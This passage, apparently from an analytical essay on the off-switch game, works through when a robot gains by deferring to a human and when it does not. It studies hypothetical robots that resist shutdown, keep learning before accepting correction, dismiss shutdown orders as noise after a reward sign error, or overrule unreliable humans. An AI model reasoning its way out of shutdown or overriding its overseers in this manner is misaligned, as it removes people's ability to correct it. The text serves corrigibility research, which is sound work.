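The pattern along the rows does not depend on the bell curve. Suppose Rob is sure that a booking is worth 1, so Δ is 0. Now suppose it learns that the true value is either 3 higher or 3 lower, with equal probability. The booking is worth either 4 or −2, so booking at once is still worth 1 on average. But if Rob asks, Alice will approve the 4 and refuse the −2, so asking is worth 2 on average. The extra uncertainty has raised Δ from 0 to 1.

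In general, spreading a belief around the same mean leaves max{E[U], 0} unchanged, because it depends only on the mean, and never lowers E[max{U, 0}]. If a value of U splits into two on opposite sides of zero, E[max{U, 0}] rises, because the robot keeps the full gain when U is positive and the human switches it off when U is negative. If both new values have the same sign, the average stays the same. This is the convexity argument from the horse race, applied to max{U, 0}, which is flat below zero and rises in a straight line above it.

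A larger variance does not always give the robot a stronger incentive to defer. Compare two beliefs with a mean of 1. In the first, U is equally likely to be −1 or 3, which gives a variance of 4 and a Δ of 0.5. In the second, U is 0 with a probability of 90% and 10 with a probability of 10%. The variance is 9, but Δ is zero because the action can't do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude from their plots that a more uncertain robot has a stronger incentive to defer. That is correct for normal beliefs with a fixed mean. For beliefs of other shapes, added uncertainty strengthens the incentive only if it includes a chance that the robot's choice would be wrong.

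### A device in place of the human

We can now apply the removal test, starting with the human. Suppose a device sits between Rob and the booking website. It reads the sign of U, lets good bookings through and blocks bad ones. The probability of approval π is the same function of U as before and the payoffs are unchanged, so Δ is still 8.

This works because the proof represents the human only as π, a rule that links approval to utility. Wängberg and colleagues complained that the original analysis was "not fully game-theoretic", because it treated the human as an irrational player. A fixed rule may have drawbacks for studying human error, but it makes the substitution easy because it can describe a device as well as a person. Engineers already value devices in this way. *The Value of Information and Control*, part of an AI textbook, calculates the value of installing a sensor that detects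 tampering with a fire alarm. In its example, the sensor could raise expected utility by at most 1.7.

If Rob's only doubt is whether a flood has closed the hotel, an online system that rejects bookings at closed hotels could replace Alice. A defender of the agency reading could object that the substitution is a fiction because no device can read what Alice wants, which may be true of her tastes. Where only Alice can supply the answer, she is an irreplaceable source of information, but her answer is valuable for the same reason as the booking system's.

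The device also shows that Rob need not learn anything before the decision takes effect. If the device works silently, so that Rob sends off its proposal and never sees the reading, deferring is still worth 18. A second device that only displayed the sign of U and left the choice to Rob would also be worth 18. A principle from Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* covers both cases. They argue that Good's theorem may be false as a general rule, and that the right advice is to "make your act depend on the answer to a question". Looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing that. The silent device makes the booking depend on whether Alice would like the hotel, even though Rob never learns the answer. "Value of information" therefore gives the correct size of the robot's incentive, but the name is slightly misleading because the incentive comes from the match between what happens and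 what is good.

### Lightning in place of the human

That match disappears if the robot is shut down by lightning, as it did with the coin toss earlier. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered this version of the game, in which shutdown is a chance event unrelated to U. If the robot survives with probability p, waiting is worth p · E[U]. (They give the argument for a known U, but it also holds for an uncertain robot if U is replaced by its average, E[U].) This can never exceed max{E[U], 0}, so Δ is never positive. It can be zero, for example when E[U] is zero, or when E[U] is positive and the lightning is certain to miss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the indifference that Soares and colleagues reached in 2015.

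Suppose lightning stops Rob 40% of the time, as often as Alice would. Waiting is then worth 60% × 10 = 6, compared with 10 for booking at once, so Δ is −4, whereas with Alice it was 8. The robot, its belief and the risk of shutdown are the same in both cases, so the difference of 12 must come from Alice refusing the bad bookings.

For any belief with a positive mean, Δ splits into these two parts:

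Δ = Cov(π(U), U) − Pr(refusal) · E[U]

The covariance, Cov, measures how closely approval goes with high utility. It is 12 for Alice and 0 for lightning. The second part is the loss from being stopped at random, which is 4 for both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues obtain a similar split for fallible humans under normal beliefs, and also interpret the second part as the loss from a random event such as lightning.

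A robot in the lightning game has reason to protect itself. If storms shut Rob down one time in ten, it should pay up to 1 unit for a surge protector, and Alice would want it to. An incentive to avoid shutdown is dangerous only when the shutdown reflects a judgement that the robot should heed.

### What the robot has to care about

The device replaced Alice as the judge of the booking, but the booking is still for her, since U is her utility. Suppose instead that Rob can enjoy the hotel, that U is Rob's own enjoyment, and that the device tracks that. Δ is still 8. The calculation requires the robot to pursue the same quantity that the device or person uses to decide, but that quantity can be the robot's own utility.

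Good's theorem doesn't need to assume common payoffs, because the person who learns is also the one who chooses and benefits. When a human judges and a robot chooses, the theorem applies only if the robot wants what the human is judging. Common payoffs guarantee this in the off-switch game.

Suppose instead that Rob cares only about earning a commission, worth 10 on every booking. Alice still judges perfectly, and her answer still reveals the sign of her utility, but Rob has no use for that information because the commission is the same whether or not she likes the hotel. Waiting is worth 60% × 10 = 6 and booking at once is worth 10, so Δ = −4, the same as for lightning. *The Veto Variable* identifies this as the situation in which an agent has reason to remove human control, because it treats its goal as settled and human intervention as outside interference with nothing to correct.

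## The robot's uncertainty: what it must be about and what happens when it runs out

Rob has a reason to consult Alice only because it is unsure whether she would like the hotel. Why it is unsure makes no difference to the proof, because Δ depends on the robot's belief about U and on how the human's approval varies with U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues usually describe the uncertainty more narrowly, as uncertainty about what the human wants, and their summary of the result traces deference to "uncertainty about that actor's preferences".

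### Doubts about tastes and doubts about facts

A footnote in the off-switch paper points out that a robot can know the human's tastes and still lack a fact she has. Suppose Rob knows Alice's tastes perfectly. The hotel is worth 60 to her if its pool is open and −40 if it is closed. Rob thinks these equally likely, while Alice has phoned the hotel and knows which is true. Booking at once is worth 10. Asking is worth 30, because half the time Alice approves a booking worth 60, so Δ is 20. All these numbers would be the same if Rob knew the pool was open but thought Alice equally likely to like or dislike swimming, with the booking worth 60 if she likes it and −40 if she doesn't.

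Designers could therefore remove all of Rob's doubt about Alice's preferences without changing its incentive, as long as it was equally unsure about the pool instead. This supports the information reading, because Alice may have a principal's special authority over her own wishes but not over the state of a swimming pool. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which argues that a safe AI assistant has to be uncertain, also models the human's utility as one quantity, without separating beliefs from tastes.

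Asking is useful only if the human can resolve the robot's doubt. If Alice hasn't phoned the hotel and, like Rob, thinks the pool equally likely to be open or closed, she will approve the booking, because it is worth 10 to her on average. She will do so whether or not the pool is open, so asking her achieves nothing and Δ is zero, even though Rob is as unsure as before. Rob's reason to ask would have to come from uncertainty about Alice's own best estimate of U, and here he knows that her estimate is 10.

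Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that any agent that can never learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average of the reward functions it considers possible. Uncertainty changes an agent's behaviour only if some observation could reduce the uncertainty, and the human's use of the off switch is such an observation.

Doubts about tastes may still last for a different length of time than doubts about facts. Rob could learn once that Alice likes to swim and rely on that for years, but would have to learn new facts about each hotel. Even a robot that knew her tastes perfectly would have reason to consult her whenever she knew more of the facts. But Rob can check a hotel's website for a pool, while evidence about Alice's tastes has to come from her or from records of what she has done.

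### A robot with no doubt left

As the robot learns, Δ shrinks, and it shrinks very quickly when the robot's belief is normally distributed with a nonzero mean. With a mean of 1, halving σ from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts Δ from 0.004 to about 0.000002. When the mean is zero, Δ shrinks only in proportion to σ, because the robot can't tell whether the action is good or bad even when σ is small.

Corollary 1 of the off-switch paper covers the limiting case, in which the robot gives probability 1 to a single value of U. Deferring is then optimal if and only if the human is rational. To see why, put a known U into the definition of Δ:

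Δ = π(U) · U − max{U, 0}

If U ≥ 0, this is Δ = −U · (1 − π(U))

If U < 0, this is Δ = U · π(U)

(The published version of this equation has the two cases the wrong way round. Taken literally, it would make Δ at least zero for every human, which contradicts the corollary.)

Neither expression can be positive. Δ is zero if the human is certain to answer correctly, approving a good action or refusing a bad one, and negative otherwise. If Rob knows that a booking is worth 10, and Alice refuses good bookings by mistake one time in ten, asking her loses 1 on average.

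A robot that is certain of U is therefore indifferent at best. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* reaches the same conclusion. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of games that includes the off-switch game, and a corrigible system is one that accepts correction.) A robot that knows U already knows how a rational human will answer, so it neither gains nor loses by asking. Indifference is weak protection because the slightest advantage to asking or not asking will decide what the robot does.

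### When asking has a price

One such advantage is the cost of asking. Alice has to read the question and think about it, and Rob has to wait. If asking costs c, the robot should ask only while Δ is greater than c. For a normal belief with a mean of 1, the robot stops at these points:

| Cost of asking | σ at which the robot stops | Chance that the human would have refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 17% |
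| 0.01 | 0.58 | 4% |
| 0.001 | 0.41 | 0.7% |

The robot stops asking well before it is certain. If asking reduces the payoff by 0.01, the robot begins to act alone while it still sees about a 1 in 24 chance that the human would have stopped it. Making that reduction ten times smaller lowers the σ at which the robot stops asking only from 0.58 to 0.41.

Learning can bring the robot to that point fairly soon. Suppose Rob's first guess about a type of hotel has a standard deviation of 2, and each past trip gives it an independent estimate whose error also has a standard deviation of 2. After n trips, the standard deviation σ of Rob's estimate is 2/√(n + 1). If the mean has settled at 1 and asking lowers the payoff by 0.01, Rob stops asking after the eleventh trip.

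The human would often want the robot to act without asking. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. Such a robot would be safe but practically useless. A better one would sometimes act without asking but still shut down when told to.

The stopping rule depends on expected harm, so a small chance of disaster can keep the robot asking. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that an action is good but assigns a 0.1% probability to a loss of 100. Δ is then 0.1, ten times the cost of asking in the example above. A robot that assigned the disaster zero probability would act without asking.

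### Keeping the robot unsure

If certainty is the problem, designers might try to build a robot that never becomes confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea in a version of the game with a designer and an unknown customer. The designer knows from market research how utilities vary among customers, and each customer gives a noisy estimate of her own utility. The designer can make the robot more hesitant by programming it to treat these estimates as less accurate than they are.

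Exaggerating the robot's uncertainty strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, because it gives too little weight to what the customer has told it. Average utility was highest when the robot was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted, and the loss from exaggerated uncertainty grew when the robot had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

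Making the robot's uncertainty impossible to resolve would be no better. If the robot expected no observation to reduce its uncertainty, it would have no reason to consult anyone and would take the action with the highest expected value under its current beliefs.

### Other ways to find out

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch and consult that source instead. Suppose Rob can read Alice's old hotel reviews, and that in the original example, where U is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, they show whether U is below −20. If it is, which has a 20% chance, Rob drops the plan. Otherwise the booking is worth 20 on average. Reading the reviews and then deciding is therefore worth 80% × 20 = 16, compared with 10 for booking at once and 18 for asking Alice. The reviews reduce the advantage of asking her over Rob's best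 alternative from 8 to 2. If asking reduced the payoff by 3, Rob would ask her without the reviews but not with them.

The reviews can even be worth more than Alice's yes or no. Suppose Rob is choosing between two hotels, each independently worth anything from −40 to 60. Proposing one of them is worth 18, as before, and a refusal ends the game. If the reviews revealed the exact value of both hotels, Rob could book the better one, or neither if both were bad. This would be worth 28.8 on average, so Rob would rather keep Alice away from the switch than propose one hotel and risk being switched off.

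But Rob could also propose the whole plan of reading the reviews and then choosing. A rational Alice would approve, since the plan can't harm her, so proposing it is also worth 28.8. Theorem 1 applies to such a plan just as it applies to a single booking. When the human is rational and asking her doesn't lower the payoff, another source of information removes the robot's incentive to defer but doesn't give it a strict reason to bypass her. The robot would have a strict reason if, for example, asking lowered the payoff, she might wrongly refuse the plan, or the rules prevented the robot from proposing it.

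*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives an example of such rules. A robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, and the human can tell it either to go ahead or to shut off. In this version, the robot decides whether to obey. If it proposes the first action in the first round and the human orders it to shut off, the robot learns that this action is bad, but it still has 99 rounds in which to ask about the other. So it ignores the order, skips a turn and proposes the second action. Giving the human a third answer, "wait", solves the problem. She can then reject the first action without shutting the robot off, so if she orders it to shut off, the robot can infer that the other action is also bad.

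### The problem of fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute regards learning as a fatal problem for the whole approach. His argument is known as the problem of fully updated deference, where "fully updated" describes an AI that has taken in all the evidence it can usefully get about its goal.

Scott Alexander's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) illustrates this with an AI that has three equally likely theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, so it concludes that the blue theory is wrong. Picking one of the other two now would give it a 50% chance of being right, while making half of each would guarantee half of the possible value.

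The AI could also let people switch it off. In this example, unlike in the off-switch game, people then pursue what they want by themselves. If they would achieve more than half of what a fully informed AI could, the AI does better by letting them switch it off. With a thousand equally likely theories instead of two, a guess would be right 0.1% of the time, so people would need to achieve only slightly more than 0.1% of what a fully informed AI could. Uncertainty seems to produce deference very easily in this example.

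Yudkowsky objects that the AI could instead resist being switched off, go on learning until it knows which theory is right, and then act on that theory. The AI would expect this to achieve nearly all of the possible value, which is more than people would achieve alone. Designers can't easily prevent this by making it hard for the AI to learn from people. The AI had reason to hand over control to people only because their choices reflect the right theory, and this also makes their choices good evidence of which theory is right.

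This argument holds even if the AI never becomes certain. In an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, Yudkowsky says the AI stops exploring once further information is worth less than what the AI gives up to get it, which is the stopping rule above. The AI can also foresee this, so it has reason to protect itself from the beginning.

The information reading predicts this loss of deference, which is a danger only if the AI ends up with the wrong goal. Alexander imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour, so it asks people, and once it learns that the answer is red, it has no further use for them.

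### Whether a fully informed robot needs correcting

Stuart Russell replied in the same exchange that "keep observing" is an action like any other, so the off-switch result applies to it too. If observing might do harm, for example by using up scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the robot has reason to let the human veto it. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees no problem. This is the same point as Rob's proposal to read the reviews. Russell's reading of the theorem is correct, but it assumes that the robot's beliefs about what people want include the truth.

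A more direct reply is that the robot resists because it believes it can serve the human's utility better by staying on. If it is right, switching it off would make her worse off, and there is nothing to correct. If it is wrong, it has a false belief, perhaps because of a programming error or a bad prior (the beliefs it had before seeing any evidence), and such errors threaten almost any design. On this view, the danger comes from mistaken learning, and losing uncertainty is harmless in itself.

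I think this reply is sound as far as it goes, but it gives up much of what people wanted from an off switch.

Designers wanted an off switch because they doubted they could write a learning procedure that ends up with the right goal. If the robot defers only until it has finished learning, they still have to get that procedure right. The robot's uncertainty could be useful in the meantime, particularly if it has a lot left to learn.

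Neth, Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about how hard it is to get the learning procedure right. Neth suggests that specifying a correct prior over human preferences is presumably as hard as specifying the preferences themselves, which the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from doing. Russell thinks the two tasks are very different. He argues that nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but people can write down a method for calculating it and prove that the method works. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences, but says that every rule anyone knows how to state would end up far from true human values. He adds that a perfect rule would produce an AI that never needs correcting, which is different from an AI that accepts correction.

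Russell also argues that the rule need not be perfect. If the AI settles on a slightly wrong utility function, but people still get 99.9% of the utility they could have had, they are probably far better off than they would be on their own. That is true, but "slightly wrong" here means that the error has small consequences. A utility function can look almost right and still recommend something terrible when a powerful system maximises it. Alexander doesn't judge between the two, but he thinks they mainly disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence would correct.

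### When the robot is certain of something false

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed a small game in which a robot has such a model. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one whose value depends on a fact about the human's preferences, θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only the human knows θ. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error in the robot's reward function, writing 2 + 52θ instead of 2 − 52θ. The robot doesn't consider the possibility of an error.

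| | True value of the risky action | Value according to the faulty robot | Value of shutting down |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| θ = 1 | −50 | 54 | 0 |

Once the robot has started on the risky action, the human can order it to shut down. The faulty robot ignores the order. It assumes that the human gives the best possible order except for rare random slips. It believes that continuing is worth either 2 or 54 and shutting down is worth 0, so it concludes that an order to shut down must be a slip. A random slip is equally likely whatever θ is, so the order gives the robot no information. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. Since she cannot gain more than 2 in the other cases, the game has a negative expected value for her whatever orders she gives.

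The faulty robot has plenty of uncertainty. Its two possible values for the action are 52 apart, a wider gap than in many robots that would defer. But both values are positive, and Theorem 1 guarantees a strict incentive to defer only if the robot thinks the action might do harm. Carey notes that a mistaken prior would cause the same problem as a mistaken reward function. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes this as correction at a single level, where people can correct the robot's beliefs about its objective but not the assumptions from which it forms them.

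Thorstad expects shutdown requests to be more persuasive. His dog would rather eat what it picks up on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI might prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop. The request is a credible sign that continuing could end very badly, especially if people can say how worried they are, and this should make the AI more willing to shut down. Thorstad argues that critics who deny this have to assume that the AI is badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them, even when people state them emphatically, and that they have to defend that assumption.

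In Carey's game, a single sign error is enough to make the robot treat an emphatic warning as noise. However, Carey chose the 10% chance of an error for illustration, and the game doesn't show how often real systems would make one. The result also depends on the robot completely ruling out the correct reward function. If the robot gave that function even a modest probability, an order to shut down would be strong evidence for it, because such orders are rare accidents under the faulty function.

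Carey considers a proposal by Smitha Milli and colleagues for detecting a bad model before it does damage. The robot obeys the human for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts her orders. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying her after the trial. But suppose the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one. The human always orders the good action, and the robot records every prediction as correct. When the trial ends, it performs the bad action every time.

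Carey argues that an off switch is for emergencies in which everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the robot having a correct prior and reward function. In a second version of the game, the programmers hard-wire the robot to obey shutdown orders. The human can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one anyway. This is worth 0.9 to her, since she gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one. But if the faulty robot can reach the risky outcome without passing the point where she could stop it, it does so, and the game has a negative value again.

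Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The robot must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module, and some small incentive to keep it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to make an agent accept updates whatever its goal. It adds that building an agent that tries to optimise a human's utility, as the off-switch result requires, is a difficult open problem.

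## The human's reliability: how informative the verdict must be

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with nobody else on board. They write that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car has little doubt that its task is to drive safely to the school, and if something did go wrong, the toddler could hardly understand the problem, let alone respond well to it. This argument depends on the child's limited judgement, so it wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

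Theorem 1 assumes a human who never makes a mistake. If a coin toss or a lightning strike decided whether the robot was switched off, the robot would have no reason to wait. Real people fall between these extremes, and how much human error a robot should tolerate depends on what it already believes.

### Theorem 2

To model human error, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a "noisily rational" human, who approves an action with probability

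π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

The number β measures the human's unreliability. As β approaches zero she becomes rational, and as it grows her answers approach a coin toss. Her mistakes are most common when little is at stake. With β = 1, she approves an action worth 3 about 95% of the time, but one worth 0.5 only 62% of the time.

Theorem 2 covers this human and many others. If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

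Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the approval probability rises with U, and C is the event of a correction, in which the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. A correction is a refusal when μ is positive, because the robot would have acted, and an approval when μ is negative, because the robot would have switched itself off.

The proof uses a standard identity for normal distributions:

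E[U · π(U)] = μ · E[π] + σ² · E[π′]

The left side is the value of deferring. When μ is positive, acting alone is worth μ. Subtracting this turns μ · E[π] into −μ · (1 − E[π]), and 1 − E[π] is the probability of a refusal. When μ is negative, the robot's best alternative is worth 0, so μ · E[π] stays as it is, and E[π] is the probability of an approval. In both cases this part equals −|μ| · Pr(C). (The proof sketch in the paper has the two cases the wrong way round, but the theorem is correct.)

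These are the two parts of Δ from the lightning example, rewritten for normal beliefs. The covariance term, σ² · E[π′], is the gain from a verdict that tracks U, and |μ| · Pr(C) is the loss from random corrections.

If approval becomes less likely on average as U rises, E[π′] is negative and the robot should never defer. A human who always gave the wrong answer would still be perfectly informative about the sign of U, but a robot should ask her only if it is free to do the opposite of what she says.

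For the noisily rational human, E[π′] equals E[π(1 − π)]/β. The quantity π(1 − π) is largest when she is equally likely to approve or refuse, and close to zero when her answer is predictable. If the robot can predict that she will approve almost anything it proposes, it gains little by asking.

The theorem gives a simple formula for a slightly different human, who perceives U with a normally distributed error of standard deviation τ and approves if what she perceives is positive. With s = √(σ² + τ²),

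Δ = (σ²/s) · φ(μ/s) − |μ| · Φ(−|μ|/s)

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* derives a more general version, in which the robot is also unsure what the alternative to its proposal is worth. When τ is zero, the formula reduces to the one for a rational human. For a robot with a mean of 1, Δ falls to zero at these levels of error:

| Robot's uncertainty σ | Largest tolerable error τ | Chance that she then refuses an action worth 1 |
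|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 13% |
| 2 | 3.3 | 38% |

A robot should defer even to a poor judge if it is very uncertain, but only to a superb one if it is fairly confident. If μ is zero, the robot loses nothing from random corrections, so it should defer to anyone whose answers are even slightly better than chance.

### The condition for other beliefs

Theorem 2 requires a normal belief. Wängberg and colleagues drop that requirement and use separate error rates for good and bad actions. (They represent a human who errs as one who wants the opposite outcome, which is why they call the game non-cooperative.)

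Suppose the human approves a good action with probability r₊ and blocks a bad one with probability r₋. Write G for the expected gain from good actions, Pr(U ≥ 0) · E[U | U ≥ 0], and L for the expected loss from bad ones, Pr(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0]. Then

Acting: G − L

Deferring: r₊ · G − (1 − r₋) · L

Subtracting the value of acting from the value of deferring leaves r₋ · L − (1 − r₊) · G, so deferring is better than acting when

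r₋ · L > (1 − r₊) · G

In words, the expected loss from bad actions that the human blocks must exceed the expected gain from good actions that she wrongly blocks. Deferring must also beat switching off, which it does when r₊ · G > (1 − r₋) · L. (Two of the formulas that Wängberg and colleagues print contain the probability that the human is rational where the probability that she errs belongs. Taken literally, their condition would mean that the robot never prefers acting to deferring.)

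Suppose that, by the car's estimate, driving on has a 99% chance of being worth 10 and a 1% chance of being worth −100 because of a fault. The toddler presses the switch 30% of the time when there is no fault and 40% of the time when there is one. Deferring prevents an expected loss of 1% × 40% × 100 = 0.4 and gives up an expected gain of 99% × 30% × 10 = 2.97, so the car should not defer. An adult might press the switch 1% of the time when there is no fault and 90% of the time when there is one. Deferring to the adult prevents an expected loss of 0.9 and gives up an expected gain of only about 0.1, so the car should defer.

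This comparison doesn't depend on who owns the car or has the right to give it orders. The car would have the same reason to defer to a stranger who was as accurate as the adult. An employee, by contrast, may have to follow a manager who is often wrong. The car's response to human error therefore supports the information reading.

If the human never blocks a good action, a robot that would otherwise act does no worse by deferring, however many bad actions she lets through, because it would have taken those actions anyway. A theorem in *Human Control* (2023) about the wider family of CIRL games has a similar condition, that people never request a shutdown that isn't needed. Given this and its other conditions, the theorem implies that the robot will shut down when it is sure that a vigilant human would ask it to.

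### How much error a confident robot tolerates

Neth shows how demanding the condition can be by returning to the range of −10 to 90, which makes Rob 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel. Her verdict is now wrong with probability ε, whether the hotel is good or bad for her, which makes it a garbling of the accurate verdict. A good booking is worth 45 on average and a bad one −5, so deferring is worth

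0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking at once is worth 40, so Rob should stop deferring once the error rate ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth only 39.7.

Errors can come from communication as well as from Alice's judgement. Neth mentions a noisy line on which Rob hears "no" when Alice said "yes", as well as lies, self-deception and strategic answers. Engineers might fix the line, but people will still misreport what they want. Neth doubts that designers could solve the problem by making the robot ignore these possibilities, because many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, require an accurate model of human psychology.

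With a uniform error rate, each percentage point of error lowers the value of deferring by 1% of E|U|, the average size of the stakes. The robot therefore tolerates an error rate of up to Δ/E|U|, where Δ is the incentive it would have with a rational human. If Rob's belief always covers a range of 100 units, his tolerance falls quickly as he becomes more confident:

| Rob's range for U | Confidence that the booking is good | Highest tolerable error rate |
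|---|---|---|
| −50 to 50 | 50% | 50% |
| −40 to 60 | 60% | 31% |
| −25 to 75 | 75% | 10% |
| −10 to 90 | 90% | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 99% | 0.01% |

As Neth points out, whatever the error rate, a sufficiently confident Rob will book without asking.

The fall is steep partly because, under these beliefs, the worst outcome Rob considers possible becomes milder as he grows more confident. A robot that is 99.9% sure an action is worth 1, but sees a 0.1% chance of a loss of 100, would still defer to a human who is wrong up to 9% of the time.

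The kind of mistake the human makes also matters. Neth's Alice is as likely to refuse a wonderful hotel as a mediocre one. A noisily rational Alice makes most of her mistakes in close cases, so Rob could tolerate many more mistakes from her. With the same range of −10 to 90, he should keep asking as long as β is below about 6.6, where she is wrong about 8% of the time. At that level, she approves a booking worth −5 about a third of the time, but refuses one worth 45 only about once in 900 times.

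This example also shows a limit of Wängberg and colleagues' condition. They present it as valid for every pattern of human error, but it uses only her average error rates for good and bad actions. At a β of about 6.6, it implies that booking at once is better than asking by about 1.7 units, when the two are in fact equally good. Whatever the pattern of her errors, deferring beats acting when the actions she would refuse are harmful on average.

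### A robot that can disobey

In the off-switch game, the robot makes one proposal and receives one verdict. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives a long series of orders and may disobey any of them. The human's utility from an action is a weighted sum of the action's features. For a traveller choosing a hotel, these might be price, noise and distance from the beach. Only the human knows the weights, so the robot estimates them from her orders so far and takes the action that has the highest estimated utility.

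Milli and colleagues call the extra utility a robot earns over always obeying its autonomy advantage. They proved that this advantage is never negative for a robot that has a correct model and makes the best use of the human's orders. Such a robot always obeys if and only if the human is rational. It can do better than a fallible human because it can infer what she cares about from many orders and then recognise which of them were mistakes.

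In the simulations, the robot chose among 10 actions with 10 features each, and both the features and the human's weights were random. The human was noisily rational with β = 2, so she was about 2.7 times as likely to order one action as another worth 2 less. The robot estimated her weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that made her orders most probable and ignoring any prior belief about the weights.

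As the robot learned what the human wanted, its advantage rose towards the highest possible level, and its obedience fell until it followed only the orders that were best for her. With a less rational human, the robot gained more in the end but took longer to do so because her orders were poorer evidence of what she wanted.

These results assume the robot knows which features matter. When Milli and colleagues left out features the human cared about, the robot disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed. They conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

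Milli and colleagues also tested a ten-order version of the trial period that Carey later criticised. It improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm the others. They recommend that robots eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience for now.

### A robot that learns from a fallible human before asking

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, the human first sends the robot a list of her preferences between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot uses the list to estimate her utility for other recipes. It can then make a new recipe, keep to the best one she knows, or let her choose. Random errors affect both her list and her final choice.

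Her unreliability now has two opposite effects on the robot's incentive to ask her. A list with more errors leaves the robot less sure of her tastes, which strengthens the incentive, but her final choice is also less trustworthy, which weakens it. As in the original game, a robot that is certain of her utilities never defers to an error-prone human. Deference therefore requires both that the robot be uncertain and that her choice be worth more to it than its own best guess.

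The paper then reports 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 error-prone preferences. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's utilities never deferred, because it treated that estimate as certain. Three robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and they made similar decisions even though some calculated that uncertainty more accurately than others. A rough measure of uncertainty may therefore be enough for deciding when to defer.

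Some of the human's apparent errors may come from the form of the question. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, which builds on the signalling game, considers a human, Alice, who has two goals, such as price and comfort, and no fixed way of trading one against the other. If Rob makes her choose every time, she may pick the cheap hotel on Monday and the comfortable one on Friday. Rob will see this as random error, which will be greatest when the two goals conflict. The paper's remedy is to let Alice answer that she can't compare the options. According to the paper, developers who train language models on human preferences usually don't allow this answer.

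### Whether a robot should overrule an unreliable human

A referee for Neth's paper objected that a robot should not always defer if it has reason to doubt the human's answers. Milli and colleagues make the same point with the example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual mode. On this view, the loss of deference is not a defect, because Δ turns negative only when the robot estimates that deferring would make the human worse off.

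Neth accepts that the robot is being rational, but argues that its behaviour is acceptable only if it started with a reasonable prior. The robot defers to a perfectly reliable human under almost any prior, but whether it defers to one who can err depends on the prior it started with.

Suppose hotels of a certain type are worth anything from −40 to 60 to people like Alice, and that Alice gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. A robot that knows this range will ask her, which is worth 16.7 on average. A second robot wrongly believes the range is −1 to 99. It would ask only if her error rate were no more than 0.01%, so it books without asking, which is actually worth 10 on average. Its overconfidence leaves Alice 6.7 units worse off per booking. If she never made mistakes, both robots would ask, and the second robot's bad prior would do no harm.

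Neth borrows a higher-stakes example from Russell, in which a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot is confident that people would accept this, and thinks they might answer wrongly, it may go ahead without asking. A robot that saw even a small chance of a terrible loss would tolerate more human error before it stopped asking, but whether it sees that chance also depends on its prior.

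I find Neth's answer convincing as an objection to the guarantee, though it doesn't show that robots should defer to everyone. The toddler's car should ignore the toddler. But a car with good judgement and a car with a badly mistaken model of people would both overrule their passengers for what looks to them like the same reason.

One way to make a robot depend less on its prior is to use maximum-likelihood estimation, which needs no prior, as Milli and colleagues do in their simulations. They prove that, if the human is noisily rational, such a robot obeys her first order whenever some set of feature weights would make that order the best choice. Misjudging how often she errs doesn't change the robot's actions. But the robot still needs the right list of features, so some of the risk moves from errors in the prior to errors in the list. The signalling-game paper suggests designing priors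 that favour deference, but leaves that to future work.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead proposes separate safety objectives that take priority over the task. A robot that puts obeying a shutdown order above its task doesn't need to estimate how reliable the person is. But it would also stop if a toddler pressed the switch, so its designers would have to decide in advance who can reach the switch.

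## Listening to the human and being bound by the human

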